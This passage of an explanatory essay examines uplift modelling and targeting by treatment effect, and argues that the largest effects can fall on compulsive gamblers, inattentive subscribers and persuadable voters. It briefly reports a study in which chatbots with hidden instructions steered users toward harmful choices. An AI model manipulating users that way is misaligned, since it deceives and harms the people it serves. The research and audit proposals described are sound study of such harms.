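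The intervention can also be a product feature, such as the system that builds a user's playlists. In *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues (2020) compared ways of choosing which of four such systems would lead each user to play the most songs. They used 770 million records from Spotify, which had assigned the systems at random. A model trained to directly pick the best system produced a 28% larger gain than models that first predicted outcomes or effects. This figure compares two gains, so if the other methods had raised listening by 1%, the direct method would have raised it by 1.28%. Rößler, Guse and Schoder (2022), in *The Best of Two Worlds*, mistakenly describe the result as a 28% increase in engagement.

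Spotify also wanted to win paying subscribers and keep existing ones, but found those goals too hard to optimize directly. The researchers used the number of songs played because it was available for every user and less noisy than other measures of engagement. A targeting system built this way finds people whose measured behaviour will change, whether or not that behaviour is what the company or the user ultimately cares about.

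### Keeping customers and setting terms

Some of the strongest arguments for targeting by effect come from customer retention. Rößler and colleagues cite a 2018 study by the marketing researcher Ascarza, who found that contacting the customers most sensitive to a retention campaign worked significantly better than contacting those most likely to leave. *ML Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (Shteingart, Parush and colleagues, 2022) says published research has found up to a threefold advantage. Many customers who are likely to leave are "lost causes", who will leave whether or not they are contacted, and some are "sleeping dogs", who are more likely to leave if contacted.

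*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which an unnamed subscription business had been sending retention messages to the 34.69% of customers it considered most likely to leave. A causal forest selected only 6.47%, and left out customers with very low retention scores because the messages tended to drive them away. The improvement in retention is less certain than the reduction in messages. One standard method of estimating the result from experimental records gives a gain of 3.4 points, from 92.4% retention under the old rule to 95.8% under the new one. A version that corrects for chance differences in how many customers each estimate rests on gives a gain of only 0.4 points, from 93.0% to 93.4%.

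Companies can also use estimated effects to decide what terms each customer gets. Sapru describes an online shop that gave a reward to customers who spent above a threshold. The shop tested a rule that lowered the threshold only for the roughly 12% of customers who were expected to bring in more revenue as a result. Revenue was 0.36% higher than when everyone had the higher threshold, and the share of customers who earned the reward was 5.49% higher. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017), in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, applied uplift modelling to the prices of priority boarding and seat reservations and found that it produced 15–40% more revenue than other methods. A company that sets prices this way to maximize revenue charges the most to the people least deterred by a high price.

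Sapru calls the limits on such rules "guardrails". He lists fairness requirements as possible guardrails, but the one he applied, in a trial of different reward levels, was that sales should not fall by more than 1%. This limit protects the company's revenue, and it protects customers only where their interests coincide with the company's.

### Meta's Incremental Attribution

In 2022, Rößler and colleagues wrote that companies rarely used individual effect estimates, partly because the methods were complex and unreliable. *Uplift Modeling*, a tutorial by Booking.com staff (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023), called such estimates a key trend in online retail. Meta has since added a setting that lets advertisers optimize for effect without running an experiment.

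By default, Meta directs ads toward people who are likely to buy after seeing them. Jon Loomer's Pubcast (2025), a podcast for advertisers, explains that Meta counts a purchase if the buyer clicked the ad within the previous seven days or saw it within the previous day. This approach has the same fault as a response model, because Meta's system can do well by showing ads to people who were about to buy anyway.

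The alternative, Incremental Attribution, reached Meta's Ads Manager in April 2025, according to the measurement company LiftLab. According to Meta's documentation, quoted in Social Media Today, the setting uses "models that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad". A conversion is a purchase or any other action the advertiser wants. Social Media Today adds that Meta explains little about how the models work.

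A model can't establish that an ad caused a particular purchase, but it can estimate how many purchases of a given kind would have happened without the ad. Suppose the retailer's offer is an ad, and that it puts nobody off. By the retailer's figures, the ad then caused two of every 62 purchases by regular customers who saw it, or about 3%, and ten of every 25 by occasional customers who saw it, or 40%. A system that counts all purchases equally will favour the regular customers, while one that counts only the estimated extra purchases will favour the occasional ones.

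Measuring the extra purchases an ad causes normally requires a lift test, in which a holdout group does not see the ad. Fred Leach, a Meta vice president, told the trade publication AdExchanger that Meta had already trained its system on data from thousands of past campaigns (*Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*). Swipe Insight's *Meta Introduces Incrementality Optimization for Sales Campaigns* says the system is based on tens of thousands of holdout tests over a decade. An advertiser therefore doesn't need to withhold ads from anyone, but the prediction it gets is based on other companies' campaigns and may be wrong for its own product.

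Meta has published three different figures for the improvement. *Meta will offer a new ad delivery model* (The Keyword) and *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* (Adegbola) both report an average of 20% from early tests. When the setting became available worldwide, Meta told AdExchanger that advertisers who tested it got 46% more incremental conversions than those who ran their campaigns as usual. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* on 28 January 2026, finance chief Susan Li said the latest model produced 24% more incremental conversions than standard attribution. She added that the product had reached an annual revenue rate of several billion dollars within seven months of its launch.

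These figures come from different versions and comparisons, so they don't show a rise followed by a fall. Li gave no sample size or margin of error, and Meta has a financial interest in the result. Advertisers have the same worry about the company's measurements generally. Digiday's *Meta’s measurement and attribution updates are welcomed, but not ground-breaking* cites an advertising executive's remark that they will always question a platform "marking its own homework". The revenue is better evidence that advertisers want this kind of targeting than that it works as well as Meta says.

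### Predicting the effect of a whole campaign

In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), two academics and a Meta researcher, studied how well past experiments predict the effects of new campaigns. They used 2,226 randomized ad experiments on Meta, training a model on some of them to predict a campaign's measured effect from its characteristics and testing it on the others.

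The PIE model predicted incremental conversions per dollar with an R² of 0.88, accounting for 88% of the variation between campaigns not used to train it. The usual industry measure, last-click attribution, credits a purchase to the last ad clicked in the previous seven days, and had an R² of 0.19. The difference was smaller for decisions based on these numbers. Decisions based on PIE differed from those based on the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last-click attribution.

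This accuracy applies to campaigns, not individual people. Gordon and colleagues could check their predictions because an experiment measures a campaign's average effect. No experiment measures the effect on each individual, so nobody can calculate the same R² for individuals. Two campaigns could also cause the same number of purchases per dollar while influencing entirely different people for different reasons.

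Meta also could not use PIE in its current form to decide who sees an ad, because the model relies partly on information that exists only after a campaign has ended, such as how many people saw the ad and how many bought after clicking it. PIE measures finished campaigns without a holdout group, whereas Incremental Attribution changes who sees the ads while the campaign is running.

### What outsiders cannot see

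Some companies disclose much more than others about what goes into their models. The Spotify study lists all five characteristics it used: country, device platform, type of subscription, length of time as a user and a playlist identifier. Zhao and Harinen say that Uber's model used 139 characteristics but don't list them. Goldenberg and colleagues mention visitors' current and past searches and transactions.

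Meta's ad system uses data about people's behaviour on other websites and apps, as well as on Facebook and Instagram. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022) reports an experiment with hundreds of thousands of advertisers, in which the median cost of gaining one additional customer was $43.88 with this offsite data and would have been $60.19, or 37% more, without it. The experiment covered Meta's ordinary ad delivery, before Incremental Attribution existed, but it shows why the company has a strong incentive to keep collecting such data.

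Language models have since widened the range of possible inputs. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held in July, executives said that language models now reason about ads and user preferences together to predict "the best ad for each person", and that the ad system takes more account of what people do when they aren't looking at ads. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than a million businesses a week were using Meta's AI agents to talk to customers or complete sales, and that he expected more of these products to charge businesses only for results. He did not say whether a result would mean any sale or only one the agent had caused. Either way, Meta would earn money when the conversation ended in the action the business wanted.

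It is even harder to find out who ends up at the top of the ranking. Goldenberg and colleagues report that 47% of visitors got Booking.com's offer under the adjusted rule, but not how those visitors differed from the rest. Advertisers on Meta don't see much either. AdExchanger notes that Meta is asking them for more data, such as their profit margins, without showing them more of its own.

To learn whether people in debt or compulsive buyers get high scores, a researcher would need both the scores and information about people's circumstances. The company may never have combined the two. The experiment on loss aversion showed that estimated effects can reflect a trait the company has never recorded.

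## When the largest effects fall on the most manipulable people

Suppose an email leads four people to buy concert tickets they would not otherwise have bought. The first did not know the band was coming. The second had meant to buy a ticket but forgot. The third was undecided until the email offered a small discount. The fourth panicked because the email showed a countdown clock, although the sale had no deadline. All four have a treatment effect of one, but only the fourth bought because the email exploited a weakness in her judgement.

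For a group of similar people, the estimated effect adds these cases together and subtracts the people whom the email put off:

τ(x) = share informed + share reminded + share tipped by the discount + share pressured − share put off

An experiment measures the email's total effect on sales, not how much of it comes from informing people and how much from pressuring them. If 9% of one group buy because the email informed them and 1% because it pressured them, that group gets the same score, 0.10, as a group with the percentages reversed. A larger experiment would measure the total more precisely but still wouldn't separate the two effects. Testing a second message can help. If a plain announcement sells as many tickets to a group as the countdown clock does, pressure is probably not why that group buys. But a company that only wants to sell tickets has little reason to run this test once it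 knows which groups respond.

### How indecision magnifies an effect

Being close to indifferent works differently from learning a fact or getting a reminder, because it magnifies the effect of any message. The formula that best targeted the student-aid reminders relied on this. Its general form gives each person an inclination to act, u, and converts it into a probability with the logistic curve:

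p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a message that raises the inclination by a small amount δ raises the probability by about

τ ≈ p(1 − p) · δ

p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone with a 50% chance of acting and 0.0475 for someone with a 5% chance. The same push therefore changes the undecided person's chance of acting about five times as much, even if both people have equally good judgement.

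Equal effects can also come from pushes of different sizes. On this curve, it takes a push of 0.20 to move someone from 50% to 55% but 0.75 to move someone from 5% to 10%, and an uplift model gives both people the same score of five percentage points.

Fernández-Loría and Loría suggest that an advertiser's most promising targets are the people most interested in a product who have not yet committed to buying it. That includes a shopper hesitating over a bag, but if the advertiser is a bookmaker, it also includes someone who badly wants to bet and has resolved not to.

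### A casino with 500 bonuses

Suppose an online casino has 10,000 users and can afford to offer 500 of them a bonus for making a deposit this week. An experiment has shown how each type of user responds:

| Type of user | Number | Deposit without the bonus | Deposit with the bonus | Extra deposits if this group gets all 500 bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive gamblers | 500 | 40% | 60% | 100 |
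| Casual players | 3,000 | 10% | 15% | 25 |
| Others | 6,500 | 1% | 2% | 5 |

Offering the bonus to everyone would cause 100 + 150 + 65 = 315 extra deposits. Offering it to 500 users chosen at random would cause a twentieth of that, or about 16, and only about 25 of the bonuses would go to compulsive gamblers. Ranking users by estimated effect would give all 500 bonuses to compulsive gamblers and cause 100 extra deposits. If the casino excluded compulsive gamblers, it could gain at most 25 extra deposits.

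A response model would select the same people, because compulsive gamblers are also the most likely to deposit. Returning to this older method would therefore not protect them.

The bonus has a large effect on compulsive gamblers mostly because they are already close to depositing. On the logistic scale, it pushes them by 0.81 and casual players by 0.46. If it pushed both groups by 0.46, the compulsive gamblers' deposit rate would still rise from 40% to about 51%, more than twice the casual players' gain of five points, and they would still rank first. In that case, the casino could truthfully say that its bonus pushed addicts no harder than casual players and still send addicts every bonus, because their addiction keeps them so close to depositing. The bonus also pushes the "others" harder than casual players, at 0.70, but their deposit rate starts so low that it rises by only one percentage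 point.

The same numbers as in the casino example could describe a clinic that has 10,000 patients and can phone 500 of them about a flu vaccination. The 500 patients a call would affect most want the vaccination but keep putting it off, and a call raises the share who come in from 40% to 60%. Ranking by effect selects these patients and produces 100 more vaccinations that the patients wanted. A model fitted to the clinic's records would produce the same scores as one fitted to the casino's, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which organization was doing harm.

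### Three conditions for harm

The difference between the two cases lies in the outcome. Let L(x) be the average loss to a person of type x from each extra action, with a negative value for a benefit. The total harm from a campaign is then

Harm = Σ τ(x) · L(x), summed over the people selected

If a deposit leaves a compulsive gambler $200 worse off on balance, the casino's 100 extra deposits do $20,000 of harm. Choosing people at random would cause about five extra deposits by compulsive gamblers and do them $1,000 of harm. In the clinic, L(x) is negative, so concentrating the effect on a few people in the same way benefits them.

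Harm to susceptible people in particular depends on two further conditions. Let S measure a person's susceptibility, and let D be 1 for the people the rule selects and 0 for the rest. The rule uses only the recorded characteristics X, so

E[S | D = 1] − E[S] = Cov(E[S | X], D) / P(D = 1)

The left side is how much more susceptible the selected people are than the average customer. The right side is positive only if people whose recorded characteristics predict high susceptibility are more likely to be selected. For a rule that selects the people with the largest estimated effects, this requires that those characteristics help predict susceptibility and that susceptible people tend to have larger effects.

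Those characteristics need not include a diagnosis. Suppose the casino records only whether a user makes deposits late at night, which 400 of the compulsive gamblers and 200 of the casual players do. The estimated effect is 15 points among these 600 users and about 2.4 points among everyone else. If the casino gives its 500 bonuses to randomly chosen late-night depositors, about 333 will go to compulsive gamblers. Using this one crude characteristic raises their share of the bonuses from 5% to 67%. If nothing in the records were related to compulsion or to the size of the effect, the casino could do no better than random choice.

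Treatment effects are not always larger for susceptible people. If compulsive gamblers had a 97% chance of depositing without the bonus, the same push of 0.81 would add less than two percentage points, and an uplift model would rank casual players above them. A response model would still rank the compulsive gamblers first. Targeting by effect may therefore spare people so compulsive that they would probably deposit anyway, and concentrate on people who are struggling to resist. The same conditions apply to a chatbot trained on user feedback, with the user's approval in place of a deposit.

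### Evidence from gambling

There is good evidence that gambling offers do harm on average. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026) reports a randomized trial of opting out of these offers, led by Matthew Rockloff of Central Queensland University. The participants were 227 regular Australian sports and race bettors who had agreed in principle to opt out of marketing. In the treatment group, 96 people opted out of emails, texts and notifications from every betting company they had an account with, and sent proof. The other 131 continued to get them. Every 48 hours for two weeks, all participants reported their betting and any harms from a ten-item checklist.

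The people who opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms. Measured against their figures, ordinary marketing raised spending by about 64% and tripled the reported harms. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, since the confidence interval for harms covers a fivefold range on the scale of the statistical model. Participants also knew which group they were in, and opting out may itself have strengthened their resolve to bet less.

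Rockloff says in the University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* that the results strengthen the case for tighter regulation and potentially a complete ban. The NSW Government's *New research on wagering marketing and its impact on gambling harm* reports that bonus bets and matched deposits carried the greatest risk of harm. Its summary wrongly presents the trial's percentages as shares of people, reporting a 23% fall in the number of bets as "23% of people placing fewer bets".

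It is less certain whether the offers have larger effects on people with gambling problems. About half of the participants (52%) scored in the moderate-risk or problem range on a standard questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index, but the main results are averages for all participants. Even if the effects in the two halves differed by as much as the average effect, detecting the difference would take about four times as many people, or roughly 900. Interview studies suggest that problem gamblers respond more strongly. They link betting inducements to impulsive bets during matches, especially among problem and frequent gamblers, and people seeking treatment have said they were strongly tempted to break their resolutions.

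Gambling companies have much better data for finding these people. Researchers at the University of Sydney found that machine-learning models can help identify at-risk customers before an operator has a long record of their betting. The predictions improved substantially when customers also answered short survey questions about how many betting accounts they had and how satisfied they were with their gambling. The researchers recommend using the results to offer proportionate support, not to label customers as problem gamblers. But an operator could use the same prediction to stop sending someone bonuses or to send them more.

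Casinos already use detailed models of how individual customers respond to promotions. Marketing researchers have used 14 years of slot-machine records to estimate how sensitive individual players are to losses, and discussed how a casino could use the estimates to target them. Outsiders seldom learn who gets the offers unless a customer sues, as a recovering gambling addict did in the Sky Betting case.

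### Subscribers whom the company does not remind

A company can also exploit people by leaving them alone. In a subscription business, some of the sleeping dogs (customers who are more likely to cancel if contacted) have forgotten that they are paying.

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) estimated how much companies earn from such customers, using records for ten popular subscription services from a large American payment-card network. When a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the customer usually has to give the subscription service the new details, so continuing to pay requires a decision. Around the time of a replacement, the services lost an average of 8% of their original subscribers per month, compared with 2% in other months.

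To calculate the revenue, Einav and colleagues modelled a subscriber who has probability λ of paying attention to the subscription in any given month. An attentive subscriber cancels if the service is worth less to her than its price, while an inattentive one keeps paying. The estimates of λ averaged 0.18 and ranged from 0.045 to 0.50. Compared with everyone paying attention every month, inattention increased revenue by 87% on average, and by 14% to 230% for individual services. At the service with the largest increase, subscribers stayed for 14.2 months on average, but would have stayed for 3.9 if they had been attentive.

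Some people may instead notice the charge but put off cancelling because it takes effort. A second model, which attributes all the inertia to this effort, gives an average revenue increase of 120%. The card data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, though Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably more important.

They did not study reminders, but their inattention model implies how an uplift model would score them. Take a subscriber who no longer wants the service. Without a reminder, she stays subscribed this month with probability 1 − λ. If a reminder makes her pay attention, she cancels. The reminder's effect on retention is therefore

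τ = 0 − (1 − λ) = −(1 − λ)

At the average λ of 0.18, the effect is −0.82, and for a subscriber who notices half the time it is −0.50. Among people who no longer want the service, the least attentive get the most negative scores, so a company that maximizes retention has the strongest reason not to remind them. If a subscriber never wants the service again, she keeps paying for an average of (1 − λ)/λ extra months. At $15 a month, that costs her about $68 if λ is 0.18 and about $318 if it is 0.045.

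Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4% of cardholders who had used their card to borrow cash, an expensive kind of loan that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. The ratio of actual revenue to revenue without inertia was on average 75% larger for this group. The demographics of customers' neighbourhoods made no meaningful difference. A company with payment records could therefore identify especially profitable inattention that it would miss if it looked only at where people live.

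These estimates don't account for how automatic renewal affects who signs up, so they probably overstate the revenue from inertia. In a newspaper experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, which suggests that people partly expected to forget to cancel. Automatic renewal is also convenient for people who want to keep a service. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring subscribers to choose whether to renew every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue, without making them decide every month.

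### Whether susceptible people are easy to identify

One objection to the casino example is that it treats susceptible people as a separate group. Experiments on dark patterns, website designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, suggest that susceptibility is much more widespread. In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025) had British participants evaluate the website of an invented investment product, then offered them a chance to buy it. Some saw a neutral offer. Others saw a faint grey "reject" button, wording that shamed them for refusing, or a design that made refusing harder than accepting. The analysis covered 2,252 people.

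The designs increased acceptance overall, and the faint button worked best. Zac and colleagues found no significant sign that the designs worked better on people with lower incomes or less education, and only a slight tendency for older people to be more susceptible to some of them. Luguri and Strahilevitz found in an earlier experiment that less educated people were more susceptible. Zac and colleagues suggest that their test was more realistic, because participants who accepted the offer went straight to a payment page. They also cite a survey by Stango and Zinman in which the median American consumer showed ten of 17 possible biases, and biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated.

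This is a good reason not to assume that poor or less educated people are the easiest to manipulate, but it is weaker evidence that susceptibility cannot be predicted at all. Differences in effect are hard to detect with a couple of thousand participants, and an online company knows far more about its customers than their age, income and education. If susceptibility varies mainly within demographic groups, a company that targets people by their behaviour could find the susceptible ones even though no demographic group stands out.

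In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate their options in invented situations before and after talking to a chatbot. The neutral chatbot was meant to help, while the manipulative ones had hidden instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option. In emotional situations, such as a conflict with a friend, people shifted to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with the manipulative chatbots and 13% with the neutral one. For purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative chatbots and either 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both numbers).

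People with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in the purchasing situations (P = 0.03). Unemployed people and people who trusted AI more also tended to, but those results could more easily have arisen by chance (P = 0.08 and 0.09). In the emotional situations, the clearest result was that people with a stronger sense of social obligation made better choices. These findings are tentative, since the researchers examined many traits in a small sample. They also relate traits to harmful shifts, whereas an uplift model would estimate how much more the manipulative chatbot changed the choices of people with each trait than the neutral one did. If different traits matter in different situations, however, a model fitted to responses to one message will identify people who are susceptible to that message but may not be unusually gullible in general.

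Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions to protect them. That was a reasonable precaution, but it means the trial provides little evidence about some of the people who may be most at risk. Companies running ordinary marketing experiments usually don't exclude people with these conditions.

Even if everyone were equally susceptible, some people would be harmed more than others. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) warns that consumers in vulnerable circumstances are more likely to be harmed by subscription traps and pressure selling. A faint "reject" button may cause rich and poor people to spend £10 by mistake equally often, but the loss matters more to someone who needs the money for food. In the formula for harm, L(x) is larger for the poorer person even though τ(x) is the same.

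### Large effects that benefit people

A large effect can also be a sign that an intervention is useful. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for treating the effectiveness of a website design as evidence that it manipulates people. They propose checking instead whether the design makes people choose against their own preferences. In one experiment, 7,430 people in six European countries first said how much data protection was worth to them. They then chose between two entertainment packages, one of which was cheaper but involved selling their data. The discount was always €2.50 less than the value they had put on data protection, so choosing the cheaper package contradicted their own valuation. The share who chose it was 38% with a neutral design and 47% with dark patterns.

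In a second experiment, the researchers assigned each person a value for data protection and paid them according to their choices. They tested two versions of a page that used emotional language and a coloured button. When the page promoted the package that sold people's data, choices inconsistent with the assigned values rose by 18 percentage points. When it promoted the other package, they fell by 15 points. The two versions had similarly large effects on behaviour, but the first cost people money and the second saved them money. The casino and the clinic differ in the same way, but here the researchers could measure the difference because they knew what each option was worth to each person. A company that records only purchases lacks this information, so it cannot make the comparison.

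Aid programmes face almost the opposite problem from the casino's, because aid may have the smallest effects on the people in greatest need. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied a programme in rural Kenya in which the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000 to poor households in randomly chosen villages. The researchers used data on 4,749 households and a method based on causal forests to predict, from 16 characteristics, how poor each household would be without the money and how much the money would help it.

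The half of households predicted to be most deprived consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to benefit most, but the money raised household consumption by 64% more in the latter half. Household size was the strongest predictor of both poverty and benefit. The households that benefited most had more working-age adults, and were more likely to have received a loan in the past year and more likely to have been refused one. This suggests that they had good uses for money and trouble borrowing it. In this case, a large effect seems to reflect opportunity more than weak judgement. More deprived households did show some sign of larger effects on an index of food security, although the index was closer to a measure of food per person than of the household's total.

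Haushofer and colleagues therefore consider a planner who cares about both poverty and benefit. Such a planner ranks households by the increase in welfare,

W(Y₀ + τ) − W(Y₀),

where Y₀ is what a household would consume without help and W gives more weight to gains by the poor. Suppose W is the logarithm, one household would rise from 100 to 120, and another would rise from 200 to 230. The welfare gains are 0.18 and 0.14, so the planner helps the poorer household although the effect on it is smaller. In the Kenyan data, the differences in benefit were large enough to outweigh much of this preference. The published version, by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), concludes that targeting only the most deprived is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive.

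The planner values an effect by what it is worth to the person affected, while the casino does not. But the planner must decide whose judgment of that worth to use. Haushofer and colleagues note that W could represent the households' own preferences or those of a paternalistic planner who wants them to make more patient choices. A similar choice arises with a compulsive gambler who resolves in the morning not to bet and then makes a deposit at night. A planner who treats the deposit as a harm is using her judgment from the morning rather than the one she acted on at night.

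### Checking who gets the high scores

No published audit appears to have compared customers' uplift scores with an independent measure of their vulnerability. The fashion retailer's experiment on loss aversion probably comes closest, but the researchers did not measure loss aversion independently. Loss aversion is also so common that a correlation with it does not show that the retailer singled out people in difficulty.

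An audit would not need to be large. A betting company could take the customers whose scores put them in the top tenth, draw a random sample from them and another from the rest, and ask both groups to complete the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Suppose 20% of the top tenth have a gambling problem, compared with 5% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about

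n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.20 · 0.80 + 0.05 · 0.95) / 0.15² ≈ 72

completed questionnaires from each group. Measuring a one-point average effect on purchases took about 14,100 people in each arm in the earlier example. The audit needs so many fewer because it compares the frequency of a trait that each person can report, and does not have to estimate what anyone would have done otherwise.

Getting honest answers from a representative sample is harder, because people with gambling problems may refuse to take part or understate their losses. If a casino ran this audit and found compulsive gamblers at the top of its ranking, it would have to either keep targeting them knowingly or lose up to three quarters of the extra deposits.

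## Choosing which voters to persuade

Political campaigns, like shops, have reason to target people by treatment effect, because most of the people they contact will do the same thing whatever they hear. Effects are harder to measure in politics because the ballot is secret. Shops have sales records, but campaigns have to ask people how they plan to vote, and most don't answer.

American campaigns keep lists of registered voters and usually give each voter several scores. A turnout score estimates how likely the person is to vote, and a support score estimates how likely they are to favour the candidate. Both come from response models. A persuasion score is the political version of an uplift score.

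### The 2012 Obama campaign's persuasion score

Nickerson's *Persuasion and Persistence* describes how Barack Obama's re-election campaign built such a score in 2012. Nickerson, a political scientist, was the campaign's director of experiments. Staff drew a sample of 750,000 registered voters with working landlines in 19 states and paired them on up to 13 characteristics, such as age, party and voting history. Staff then randomly chose one member of each pair to get a phone call from a volunteer. Between 23 January and 24 February, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls.

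The volunteers asked voters whom they supported and whether they were completely certain. Only people who weren't certain were supposed to hear the persuasive part of the script, a list of talking points about wages, health costs and the security of the middle class. Volunteers could pick the points they believed in most.

A few days later, pollsters who didn't know about the experiment called both members of each pair and completed 18,554 interviews. Among people who named a candidate, 48.1% of those assigned a call chose Obama over the Republican Mitt Romney, compared with 46.0% of the holdout group. Volunteers had reached only 38% of the interviewees assigned a call. If the calls affected only the people reached, dividing the difference by 0.38 gives the effect on them, which Nickerson estimates at 5.3 points, with a standard error of 2.1.

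The campaign repeated the survey to find out how long the effect lasted. Six to ten weeks after the calls, about 81% of it remained, with an uncertainty range of roughly 20% to 140%. After about 12 weeks, Nickerson could no longer detect it. The estimate was −1.2 points with a standard error of 4.1, so the effect could have disappeared completely or still been as large as it was originally.

Analysts used the results to look for characteristics that predicted a strong response and gave voters persuasion scores based on those characteristics. Nickerson writes that the score became "the backbone of TV, digital, and field targeting".

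He says the campaign validated the score in several ways, but describes only the most obvious one: people with higher scores were more likely to tell pollsters that they were undecided. This does not test whether the score predicts the effect of a call. After being phoned, an undecided voter may stay undecided, stay at home on election day or turn against the candidate. If a call pushes everyone equally hard along the logistic curve, undecided people do respond most, but the point of building a persuasion score is to find out whether that is true. The campaign had also left undecided people out of its main measure of the calls' effect, partly because voter records predict indecision poorly.

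A direct test would compare the effect of a call on high scorers and low scorers, in data not used to build the score. Even this experiment was small for that purpose. By the earlier arithmetic, for the campaign to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two halves of the sample, the effect of being assigned a call would have to differ between them by about 4.5 points, more than twice the average effect.

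The campaign also applied the score far outside the conditions of the experiment. The people interviewed were 60 years old on average, 91% were white, and all had landlines. Some of them had responded to a conversation with a volunteer. If the analysts fitted their model to everyone assigned a call, a voter could get a high score partly because she answers calls from strangers, which doesn't indicate how she would respond to a television advertisement. The staff who ran large mail programmes seem to have recognized this problem, since they did separate experiments to find out who responded to each mailing.

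### How many voters a campaign can persuade

The Obama campaign made its calls more than eight months before the election, which may be why they worked. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine studies of their own and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero. In the existing studies of contact within two months of election day, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one person persuaded in 800. The most optimistic estimate consistent with the data is about one in 175.

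Campaigns did better on ballot measures, with an average effect of 3.2 points. In these votes, people decide on a proposed law and have no party label to guide them. Early contact in general elections could also work, but the effect didn't last. In Ohio in 2016, door-to-door canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 5.9 points. Kalla and Broockman could find no effect on the same voters by election day, and the same kind of canvassing in the final weeks had no detectable effect either. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have heard both sides and mostly follow their party.

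A message with no effect on average could still persuade some group of voters. Kalla and Broockman looked for such a group with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the AFL-CIO labour federation. Their design was more efficient than the Obama campaign's. Canvassers knocked on everyone's door and gave either the campaign's message or a placebo message, so the researchers could compare only people who had opened the door. In the Obama experiment, 62% of the interviewed people who were assigned a call never received it, and their answers added noise but no information about the call's effect.

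After the early experiments, Working America concentrated on the voters who seemed most responsive and stopped talking to those who had reacted badly, as Kalla and Broockman explain on the political science site Good Authority. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates*, a briefing for campaigns, they put the gain from such targeting at 5.6 additional votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race, compared with targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

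The briefing doesn't show how they calculated these figures, and the evidence in their research article is weaker. Working America did not randomize the later canvassing, so Kalla and Broockman compared how opinions changed among people the canvassers reached and people they didn't. This comparison is valid only if both groups' opinions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Of the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina, only Ohio's presidential race showed a statistically significant effect, of 2.75 points. The average effect across the four races was about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about one point. Kalla and Broockman warn that the positive results could be "statistical flukes".

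*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, gives a different reason to doubt that targeting can achieve much. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed 49 political advertisements to 34,000 Americans in 59 randomized experiments. Control groups watched an advertisement for car insurance. On average, a political advertisement changed voting intentions by 0.7 points in the direction its makers wanted, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

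They found little sign that the effect depended on the audience. Independents were no easier to persuade than Democrats or Republicans, and people in closely contested states responded much like people in other states. Kalla and Broockman likewise found no consistent effects among independents. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on voting intentions had a standard deviation of about two points, whether they compared whole experiments or groups of viewers defined by party and state.

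Two points is small compared with what consultants claim for targeting, but it is nearly three times the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in six are above 2.7 points and more than a third are below zero. A campaign that could tell these cases apart in advance would benefit considerably.

Individuals can respond differently even when the average response is similar across parties, because the effects on persuadables and sleeping dogs can cancel out within each party. Coppock and colleagues show that knowing a viewer's party and state does little to identify the persuadables. They did not test personality or interest in politics, because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of a few long ones.

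Campaigns may not have the right information either. The political scientist Eitan Hersh argues in *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders* (2015) that campaigns can often identify a party's loyal supporters from public records, but that essentially no public, commercial or party data show who is persuadable. Researchers identify persuadable people by asking about their political knowledge, values and whether their opinions pull them towards different parties, but campaigns don't have those answers for most voters. Hersh told Majcher, in *Voters, Algorithms, and Persuasion* (2015), that persuadability is a psychological disposition that age, gender, party and neighbourhood barely predict.

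An experiment can partly avoid this problem, because it lets analysts learn which recorded characteristics go with larger effects without measuring the underlying disposition, as with the fashion retailer and loss aversion. But if voter records only weakly predict who is persuadable, a larger experiment will mostly give a more precise estimate of that weak relationship.

Campaigns guard their models closely, so it is hard to know how much newer AI tools have changed the way they choose which voters to persuade. In *The Persuadability Illusion*, Wilson predicts that AI will help sophisticated campaigns find the right voters, while helping others target the wrong ones more efficiently and waste money. AI can extract more from a campaign's records, but the campaign still needs randomized contact and honest answers about voting to learn whom it has persuaded.

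### When contact drives voters away

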